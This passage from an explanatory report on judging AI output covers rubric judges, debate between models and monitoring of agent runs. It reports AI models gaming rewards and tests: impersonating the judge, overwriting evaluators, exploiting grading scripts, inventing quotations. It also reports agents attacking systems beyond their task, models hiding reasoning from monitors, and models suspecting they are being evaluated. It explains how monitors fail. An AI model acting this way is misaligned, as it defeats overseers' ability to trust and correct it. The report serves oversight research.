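| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These percentages describe only new credits, which probably include many borderline cases. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all the medical criteria in a sample and wrongly rejected 6.8%. These are shares of all verdicts, so its false positive rate must have been higher than 10.3%. The rise during training matters more, because it means the model being trained was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without satisfying the rubric.

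The damage also showed up on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even as its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They generated answers with the rubric in the model's prompt, then compared the probabilities the same model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the two probabilities should move closer together. In training with the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. A team could use this to decide when to stop a training run.

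### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

A stronger judge can correct a wrong verdict but not a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two problems by comparing answers from before and after training with the strong judge. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers. Strong judges that assessed overall quality without the rubric preferred the original model's answers, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi.

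The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics carried positive points, so a false statement lowered the score only if it made the answer fail a criterion. For example, an answer that gives Abigail's correct expense and accrual, but falsely adds that she must repeat the calculation every month or pay a fine, still meets every criterion in a rubric that lists only the right steps.

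Some of the preference for the original model may reflect the judges' biases, because the trained model's answers were longer and Lukassen and colleagues found that several recent judges penalize length. Expert readers would be more reliable. An expert can check the grading by reading a sample of high-scoring answers, first as a whole and then criterion by criterion. If the expert rejects a credit that the judge gave, the judge's verdict on that criterion was wrong. If the expert confirms every credit but still considers the answer poor, the rubric needs a new criterion or a deduction.

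Wrong verdicts are common even when the criteria are sound. On HealthBench, the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested agreed with the majority of human raters on only 70% to 80% of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by the cause of the error. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each cause were nearly the same. The examples below apply their categories to the lease.

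| Why the judge gives credit | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets part of the criterion | 36.0% | Gives the expense and the accrual | Gives only the expense |
| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | Explains that telephones are low-value assets | Spreads the payments without giving a reason |
| The answer mentions a related point | 29.4% | Counts the expense from 1 April 2023 | Notes that Abigail made a payment on 1 April 2023 |

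All three give a model in training an incentive to mention each criterion without meeting it. An answer with the headings "Low-value assets", "Expense for the year" and "Accrual" appears to cover the marking scheme, even if the text under them is vague. Ma and colleagues saw the same weakness in their best proof grader. It gave high marks to proofs whose sections and lemmas mirrored the marking scheme but whose central claim was false, and it treated fatal gaps as missing details.

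The grader made the opposite mistake about as often. It marked down correct proofs because the writer had first tried an approach that failed, or penalized a single flaw twice, once as a missed checkpoint and again as a deduction. The lease answer that loses three marks for one omitted payment is another case of penalizing one flaw repeatedly.

Better rubric wording can prevent some of these errors. Splitting "gives the expense and the accrual" into two criteria stops an answer that gives only one figure from getting credit for both. Requiring the judge to quote the sentence that meets each criterion makes it harder to credit something the answer never states, and gives a human checker something to verify. Deducting points for false statements removes the incentive to add claims at random. None of this helps with a proof whose quoted lemma is false, so the judge also has to check that each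 step is true, comparing it with the model solution if the proof follows a similar route.

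## Judging a debate between models

A model solution or a rubric has to come from someone who already knows what a good answer contains. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions where no such person is available. Two models take turns arguing, and a judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

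### One line of argument

The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare beaches or temperatures, because Alice would have raised a better objection if she had one. A single exchange between strong opponents therefore stands in for all the arguments they could have had.

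Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let H be a judge that can check a short argument quickly. With one adviser, the judge can confirm an answer to question q if some argument x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). When Alice has an opponent, she needs an argument x that still passes the check after every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for every". If both sides play perfectly, a quick judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Real models don't play perfectly, and people are not algorithms, so researchers have to test whether debate works in practice.

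In the first test, a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not invent any, a restriction that later experiments show to be important.

### The lease debate

Suppose the judge is not an accountant. Alice says Abigail's expense for 2023 is $7,875, and Bob says it is $10,500. Bob argues that the payments total $21,000 over two years, so the expense for one year is half of that. A judge who heard only Bob might well agree.

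Alice accepts Bob's total and points out that it comes to $875 a month, so his figure covers twelve months. The lease began on 1 April and the accounting year ended on 31 December. The judge can find both dates in the question and count nine months without learning IFRS 16, and Bob has no good reply.

The debate is harder to judge if Bob defends $3,000, the amount Abigail paid in 2023. The models then disagree about whether the expense depends on the payments or on the passage of time, and the judge can't settle that by counting months. Alice would have to quote the accounting standard, and the judge would need a way to confirm that the quotation is genuine.

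### Where known answers come in

The judge decides both debates without seeing a reference answer. Researchers still need questions with known answers to test whether debate works, and they use those answers in three places.

First, they score the judge, with the known answers as gold labels.

Second, they can train the judge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a judge trained extensively on debates about questions with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from debates between people. Its accuracy rose when it learned to give only the correct answer, and fell when it learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

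Third, researchers choose the questions. Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions that every annotator had answered correctly with unlimited time and had rated as unambiguous. They paired each right answer with the most tempting wrong one, so exactly one debater in every debate defended the right answer.

### Debates about a hidden text

Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, the judge also answered with no help, or after questioning one adviser. The researchers assigned the adviser to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

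| Help the judge received | Language model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

These 2024 figures are still the best-known evidence for debate. But the model judge's 54% is a low baseline, because a judge that always believed the adviser would score 50%. The same model scored 92.5% when it could read the story.

The hidden story is a source text rather than a reference answer, and the judge depended on the debaters for extracts from it. In a further test, model judges were most accurate with the quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to have come from the verified quotations, while the arguments seem to have given the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead the judge.

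*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with one adviser on all nine. On the three sets with a text hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest was also more accurate with debate than with no help, but giving judges the text improved accuracy more than debate did. In one of these sets, the text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so the debaters had something close to a reference answer that the judge couldn't see.

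On text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped little or not at all. As the judge, GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than when it answered the question directly. A team that has the relevant source should therefore give it to the judge before trying a debate.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser pick its own side, as it would in real use. Judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate, they rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

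A debater can find the decisive step and still lose because the judge reasons badly. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

### One critic is often enough

Newer experiments use stronger models and hide no information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it, so neither had to defend a position it judged false. The judge then marked the proposed answer right or wrong. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

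The table compares this with a single adviser defending its own answer. The gains are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
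| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less with a critic than without one. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one.

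The judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict the result, since the two puzzle judges solved the fewest and gained the most. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge. If so, the judge probably needs to be good at checking arguments. Five pairings are too few to settle this, but a team can run the same test on its own task by measuring the critic and the judge separately on questions with known answers.

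Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the false negative rate hardly changed. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. The benefit of these debates came from a single independent criticism, which takes much less compute than a full exchange.

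### Does training to win make the judge more accurate?

A model trained to win debates might learn to find the truth or just to persuade. Khan and colleagues tested this without training the debaters, by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the selection helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. When a single adviser became more persuasive, judges became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped judges only slightly on a wider range of tasks.

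In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to win debates. Model judges answered questions about long texts more accurately after this training, but not after single advisers were trained to persuade them.

The strongest test so far is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes favoured her, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers used the reference answers to measure progress. They used them as the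 reward only in a separate run, for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a criticism | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. The difference later in training matters more, because a team with no reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Some of this stability may reflect slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate.

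Here, training to win kept the judge from getting worse but did not make it better. Bob often pointed out real gaps in Alice's solutions, but he also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities in the problems and rarely conceded, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. In early runs with no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to cap his criticisms at between 50 and 150 words. They believe that without such limits, critics will by default learn to exploit the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

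### What else can sway a debate judge

**Length and emphasis.** When Khan and colleagues asked the same models for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the judge preferred the longer ones. Most debate experiments therefore limit the length of each turn. The effects of confidence and fluency are harder to measure because better arguments often have both. Bob started using bold text and emphatic language during training, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) fixes each debater's evidence, claims and conclusion in a plan, so that only the style can vary.

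Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that position bias was stronger in debates than when the judge answered alone. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet was still more than 98% confident. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant advantage to speaking last, but other researchers have reported a bias towards the second speaker. Having both debaters write at the same time avoids any effect of speaking order.

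**Quotations.** Judges sometimes accepted quotations that the checking program had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. Bob easily swayed the judge, even though it had the solution and could have checked the quotations against it. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable, although it had not helped with the normal judge.

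**Prior belief.** *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific topics before and after either a debate or advice from one adviser. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser. However, the debate group started lower, and with roughly 100 people in each group, the 8.9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

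The results for model judges were mixed. When the prompt supplied no belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the prompt supplied a false belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The low accuracy in this second condition may partly reflect the models following the prompt, which is different from already holding the belief.

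Combining several people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not raise it further. Confidence is also useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Model judges were overconfident, so filtering by confidence worked less well for them.

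### From known answers to unknown ones

Debate is meant for open questions, but all these accuracies come from questions that someone could already answer. One debater was usually defending the correct answer, whereas on an open question both may be wrong. For example, if the debaters answer $3,000 and $10,500 for Abigail's expense, both are wrong, and a judge that has to choose between them will pick a wrong answer however well it judges. The debaters in the hidden-text experiments could also read the evidence, but on an open question the stronger model may not know the answer either.

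Selecting clear questions also removes the chance for a dishonest debater to exploit ambiguity. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined 12 mistaken verdicts on TruthfulQA. In 6 of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. Questions about policy or research strategy are seldom as clear as those on a comprehension test.

A judge's failures are more likely than its successes to carry over to harder questions. A judge that accepts invented quotations when it could easily check them will probably accept them on harder questions too. Doing well when a debater can quote the decisive sentence is much weaker evidence of how a judge will do when no such sentence exists.

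### Answers with no short argument

Some true answers may have no single step that a judge can check. A proof may have a thousand steps, and a diagnosis may depend on many weak signs that each prove little. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* has the judge read the whole argument instead of concentrating on one disputed point, and accepts that this makes some questions extremely laborious to resolve and others perhaps impossible.

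Irving and colleagues reply that debaters can shorten a long argument by dividing it. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They divide that half again, and after about 20 divisions they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

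This works only if Bob can tell which half contains the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses the case where he can't, because Alice has split her argument into many steps so that neither debater can feasibly work out which one is false. Bob may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to show where the mistake is. The original method can also require too much computation from the honest side. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more.

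In the 2025 proposal, Bob estimates the probability that each step is true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. Suppose he gives each of a thousand steps a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so he can doubt the conclusion without rejecting any particular step. Alice can't show that his estimate for the false step is wrong, because she can't tell that step from the others.

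This removes the advantage of hiding a mistake in a long argument, but it may also hurt an honest Alice. If her thousand steps are all true but nobody can confirm them individually, Bob's 37% is just as hard for her to challenge. The judge would then be right not to trust the argument, but would still not have the answer.

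## Monitoring what an agent does

A monitor has to assess a whole course of action, whereas a debate judge chooses between two answers. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its ledger and asks it to record Abigail's telephone lease for 2023 so that the year-end check passes. The agent might read the contract, calculate the expense, post the entries and run the check. Researchers call the record of these steps a run.

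The monitor is now often another language model, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. It can read each command and its result, the agent's written reasoning, or both. Taylor and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor should detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and strategies that nobody approved.

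Nobody can write a reference for a whole run, because too many runs are acceptable. The agent could open the ledger before the contract, count by the month or by the year, and post one entry or several. A monitor that compared these runs with a single reference run would wrongly flag most of them. Harmful runs are also rare, so a team can't collect many examples by waiting.

### What can stand in for a reference

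The user's instructions are the most obvious substitute for a reference answer. They give the monitor a source to check actions against, and some harmful actions are recognizable only to a monitor that knows the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had internet access, as a real attacker would. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems outside the task. The same kind of command may be acceptable against a practice target, so the monitor has to know which target the task specified.

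AISI responded with tighter limits on internet access and with monitoring during the runs. Such limits amount to a list of permitted actions, which a program can enforce without judgement. But an agent can still use a permitted action for the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that needs permission to edit the ledger can use it to delete another supplier's invoice.

The expected end state is the closest thing to a real reference. After a good run, the ledger shows an expense of $7,875 and an accrual of $4,875, whatever steps the agent took. But an agent can reach the right state in the wrong way, or satisfy the checking program without reaching that state. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 frontier models on tool-use tasks, in which the models exploited the grading scripts at rates between 0% and 22.3%. The agent also must not be able to tamper with the check. In another experiment they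 describe, a small model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

Finally, the monitor can read other runs of the same task to learn what is normal. The table applies each substitute to the lease.

| Stand-in | A fault it can expose | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | Deleting another supplier's invoice, which nobody requested | Rewriting the year-end check, if the user only said to make it pass |
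| List of permitted actions | Emailing the contract to an outside address | Deleting the invoice with a tool the agent is allowed to use |
| Expected end state | Recording $3,000 as the expense | Correct lease figures, with damage elsewhere in the ledger |
| Other runs | Rewriting the check, if one run in ten does it | Rewriting the check, if nine runs in ten do it |

### Reading ten runs together

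Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether a monitor does better when it reads several sessions at once. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding sessions, some of which contained a hack, a way to score well without doing the work properly. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81% of them. The resulting set, TRACE, has 517 sessions averaging 26 turns each, and 249 of them are harmless.

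The researchers then tested how well six models detected hacks in single runs and in groups of five or ten, with harmless runs making up 25% to 90% of each group. GPT-5.2, the best, had a macro-F1 of 0.45 on single runs and 0.63 when it compared ten. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on single runs but missed most of the hacks, and its score rose by 34 points in groups of ten.

The starting point of 0.45 is very low, since tossing a coin would score about 0.50 on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs. The prompt may partly explain this. The version Deshpande and colleagues publish tells the model to compare several runs and find the outliers, which it couldn't have done if they also used that prompt for single runs.

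The groups also seem to have mixed runs from unrelated tasks, so GPT-5.2 could not have improved by seeing how other agents handled the same problem. It may have benefited from seeing what ordinary work looks like, or from an instruction that implied some runs were bad. Showing it ten attempts at the same task might help more, but this experiment didn't test that.

Reading more runs did not solve the problem of hacks that depend on the meaning of the task. Deshpande and colleagues also scored how well the models identified the kind of hack, averaging over group sizes. Scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical hacks, such as rewriting a test, and from 0.0 to 0.4 for hacks that followed the task's literal instructions but missed its purpose. On the lease task, for example, an agent might copy the expense from an example in its instructions instead of calculating it. Every command looks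 normal, so the monitor has to infer that the user wanted a program that works for other leases too. The human reviewers did well on both kinds.

The models' explanations show that some of their judgments relied on spurious cues. The models often cleared a run because the user had accepted the result, even when the user had failed to notice the hack. They also cleared runs too readily when the agent openly described a fault in its work, such as inefficient code. They tended to classify deliberately poor solutions as ordinary bad engineering.

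### When most runs share the fault

Comparing runs to find a fault relies on the fault being unusual. In TRACE, models identified hacks better as the share of harmless runs rose from 25% to 90%. If nine of ten agents rewrite the year-end check and one does the accounts, a monitor that looks for outliers could flag the honest run and clear the other nine.

This is especially dangerous during training, because an exploitable error makes the faulty behaviour more common. A monitor that compares only the latest runs with each other may work at first but fail once the exploit has spread. The team can instead compare new runs with a set of earlier runs that people have checked.

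*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares two groups of runs in this way. The researchers compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary programming tasks with about 26,000 on altered tasks from ImpossibleBench, which an agent can pass only by cheating. The tool looked for types of action much more common in one group. Without being given a description of cheating, it found separate clusters for changing the tests, adding special cases and storing information between calls to game the evaluation. A person still had to read the clusters and decide whether they showed cheating, since a new type of action can also be a harmless response to a new type of task.

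### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless runs, which produces 9,999 false alarms. Only 80 of its 10,079 alarms, or about 0.8%, are for harmful runs.

In general, if h is the share of runs that are harmful, c is the share of those that the monitor catches and f is its false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

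hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

The table keeps h at one in 10,000 and c at 80%, and changes only f.

| Harmless runs flagged | False alarms per million runs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% | 0.790 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% | 0.799 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 44% | 0.800 |

Catching more harmful runs hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct. If a monitor caught all 100 harmful runs but still flagged 1% of harmless ones, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the first monitor in the table creates 840 hours of work and the second creates 90.

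J barely changes between the rows, although the monitors would be very different to work with. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, uses a measure that multiplies the share of harmful runs caught by the share of harmless runs cleared, and it also barely changes, from 0.792 in the first row to 0.799 in the second. Neither measure depends on how common harm is, so a team can't use either one to work out how many of its alarms will be real.

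Given these figures, half of all alarms will be real only if the monitor flags no more than one harmless run in 12,500, which is a high standard for any stand-in reference. If a list of permitted actions omits something that one harmless run in 100 needs, that omission alone would cause about 10,000 false alarms per million runs. An end-state check that accepts only $7,875 would cause about as many if, in one good run out of 100, the agent counts the lease by days and records $7,900.

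Whether a monitor judges single steps or whole runs also affects how often it raises false alarms. A monitor that checks each of 26 steps separately, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each, will flag about 2.6% of harmless runs if the errors are independent.

On TRACE, every model flagged the same 3.5% of harmless runs, which Deshpande and colleagues consider a sign of consistency. If a monitor flagged that share of harmless runs in real use and caught 80% of harmful ones, and one run in 10,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 440 would be real. The share of real alarms would probably be higher in practice, because the researchers designed TRACE's harmless runs to be hard to recognize as harmless.

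An imperfect stand-in can serve as a second check on runs that the monitor has already flagged. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. Of the 10,079 alarms, it keeps 72 real and about 100 false, so 42% are now real. It also rejects eight real alarms, so those runs are missed. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one language model flags a harmless run, another often will too, and the three best models on TRACE agreed with each other about 91% of the time. A second check that uses different evidence, such as the final state of the ledger, is more likely to remove the false alarms.

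Alarms are much more often right where misconduct is common. If one run in ten contains a hack, as can happen in training, about 90% of the first monitor's alarms in the table are correct. This makes comparison across runs awkward to use, because it needs faults to be rare, but the rarer they are, the more the false alarms outnumber the real ones. Even the groups in TRACE that best suited this method had one hacked run in ten, a thousand times the rate in the table.

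### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of intent. If the agent writes that it will change the year-end check because the real figures don't pass, the monitor hardly needs a reference answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better when they saw the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more.

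However, the model being judged writes this evidence itself, and training can change what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains how Google discovered this when a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning during one training run. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often, but took more of them without mentioning them. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have recorded an improvement. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize a model's written reasoning.

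Anthropic has made a related mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error during Claude Mythos's training exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A team that monitors someone else's model may therefore not know whether training has put this kind of pressure on the model's reasoning.

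Reasoning can also become less informative without any mistake in training, because a monitor sees only the thinking that a model writes down, and newer models can do more without writing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's tests with mathematics problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding to rewrite an accounting check takes much less thought than these problems, so a model may be able to do it without writing anything down.

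AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when told to, so it doesn't show how often they hide things in normal use.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported more encouraging results. Models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and they became worse at it with more training after the initial stage. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The two findings may differ because the models were trained differently. Wang and colleagues also found that models that predict text better can reason better without writing their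 reasoning down. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

Some evidence suggests that training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less revealing, and monitoring improved in all three. It is not yet known whether this works as well on a frontier model.

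For now, an agent's written reasoning is more useful for detecting misbehavior than for ruling it out. A plain statement that the agent is about to falsify the accounts is strong evidence, because harmless runs should rarely contain one. The absence of such a statement is weak evidence of good behavior if the model could have made the decision without writing it down. The monitor should therefore read the actions as well, and should not clear a suspicious action because the reasoning sounds innocent. Reading only the actions isn't enough either: 凤凰网 reports that recent models in AISI's simulated tests got past a monitor that did so more often than earlier models did, although AISI still considers monitoring useful.

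When Anthropic's researchers investigate misconduct by models, they are similarly cautious about written reasoning. They also consider what the model seems to have believed, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. If the agent rewrites the year-end check only when the real figures fail it, comparing those runs with others is informative even if the reasoning never mentions the check.

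### Planting harmful runs

To measure how many harmful runs a monitor misses, a team needs runs that it already knows are harmful. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the team would have to examine about a million ordinary runs to find 100, so teams usually create harmful runs instead. Someone can edit the record of a harmless run so that it shows the agent deleting an invoice, or have a model write a harmful run from a description, as in TRACE. The gold label then comes from how the run was made.

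Such labels still need checking. The engineers who reviewed TRACE rejected about a fifth of the generated runs, most often when it was debatable whether something counted as a hack. ImpossibleBench avoids much of this checking by giving agents tasks with no honest solution, so any run that passes must have cheated. But this works only for cheating that leads to a pass.

A planted set also makes the alarms look more trustworthy than they are. If half the runs in the set are harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of them and flags 1% of the rest, almost 99% of its alarms will be correct. In the earlier example, less than 1% of the same monitor's alarms were correct. The team can measure the catch rate on planted runs, but it has to measure false alarms on a large number of ordinary runs.

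Planting becomes less reliable when the agent takes part. In a live test, the team gives the agent a chance to misbehave and watches what it does. If the agent suspects a test, it may behave well, leaving the team few harmful runs to measure the monitor with. It may also misbehave in a different way, or write less about it. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, and OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. The catch rate from such a test may not apply to an agent that believes its work is real.

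An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may also become harder to detect. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. Its researchers found that metagaming increased in safety tests, tests of ability and games, and they warn that models may stop writing it down. If a team discards every run in which the agent mentions a test, the remaining runs could still include some in which the agent suspected a test but didn't mention it.

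Edited records avoid this problem because someone inserts the fault after the agent has finished. But the inserted fault may look artificial. If the agent carefully reconciles every account and then deletes an invoice for no reason, a monitor may catch the abrupt change in style and still miss a real case in which the whole run leads up to the deletion.

Real incidents make better test cases. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had found by reading runs, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. In one case, a configuration mistake had made a test impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. Such examples are few and biased towards misconduct that somebody was able to notice, so AISI treats the amount of cheating its monitor detects as a lower bound.

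## Combining references with free judgement

Combining a reference with a judge's own assessment removes more false alarms if the two rely on different evidence, as with a second check on an agent's flagged runs. If a judge wrongly believes Abigail's expense is $3,000, it will still reject $7,875 after writing its own reference, and adding another model that makes the same mistake won't help. An accountant's answer, the text of IFRS 16 or a program that does the arithmetic could change the verdict.

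Giving a judge more material doesn't always help. In FRANK, adding reference summaries made a judge that already had the article less accurate. A rubric written from a reference, however, gives the judge facts it may otherwise lack. For any combination, the team can count how many of the judge's mistakes the addition corrects and how many correct verdicts it makes wrong.

### A rule checker first, then a model

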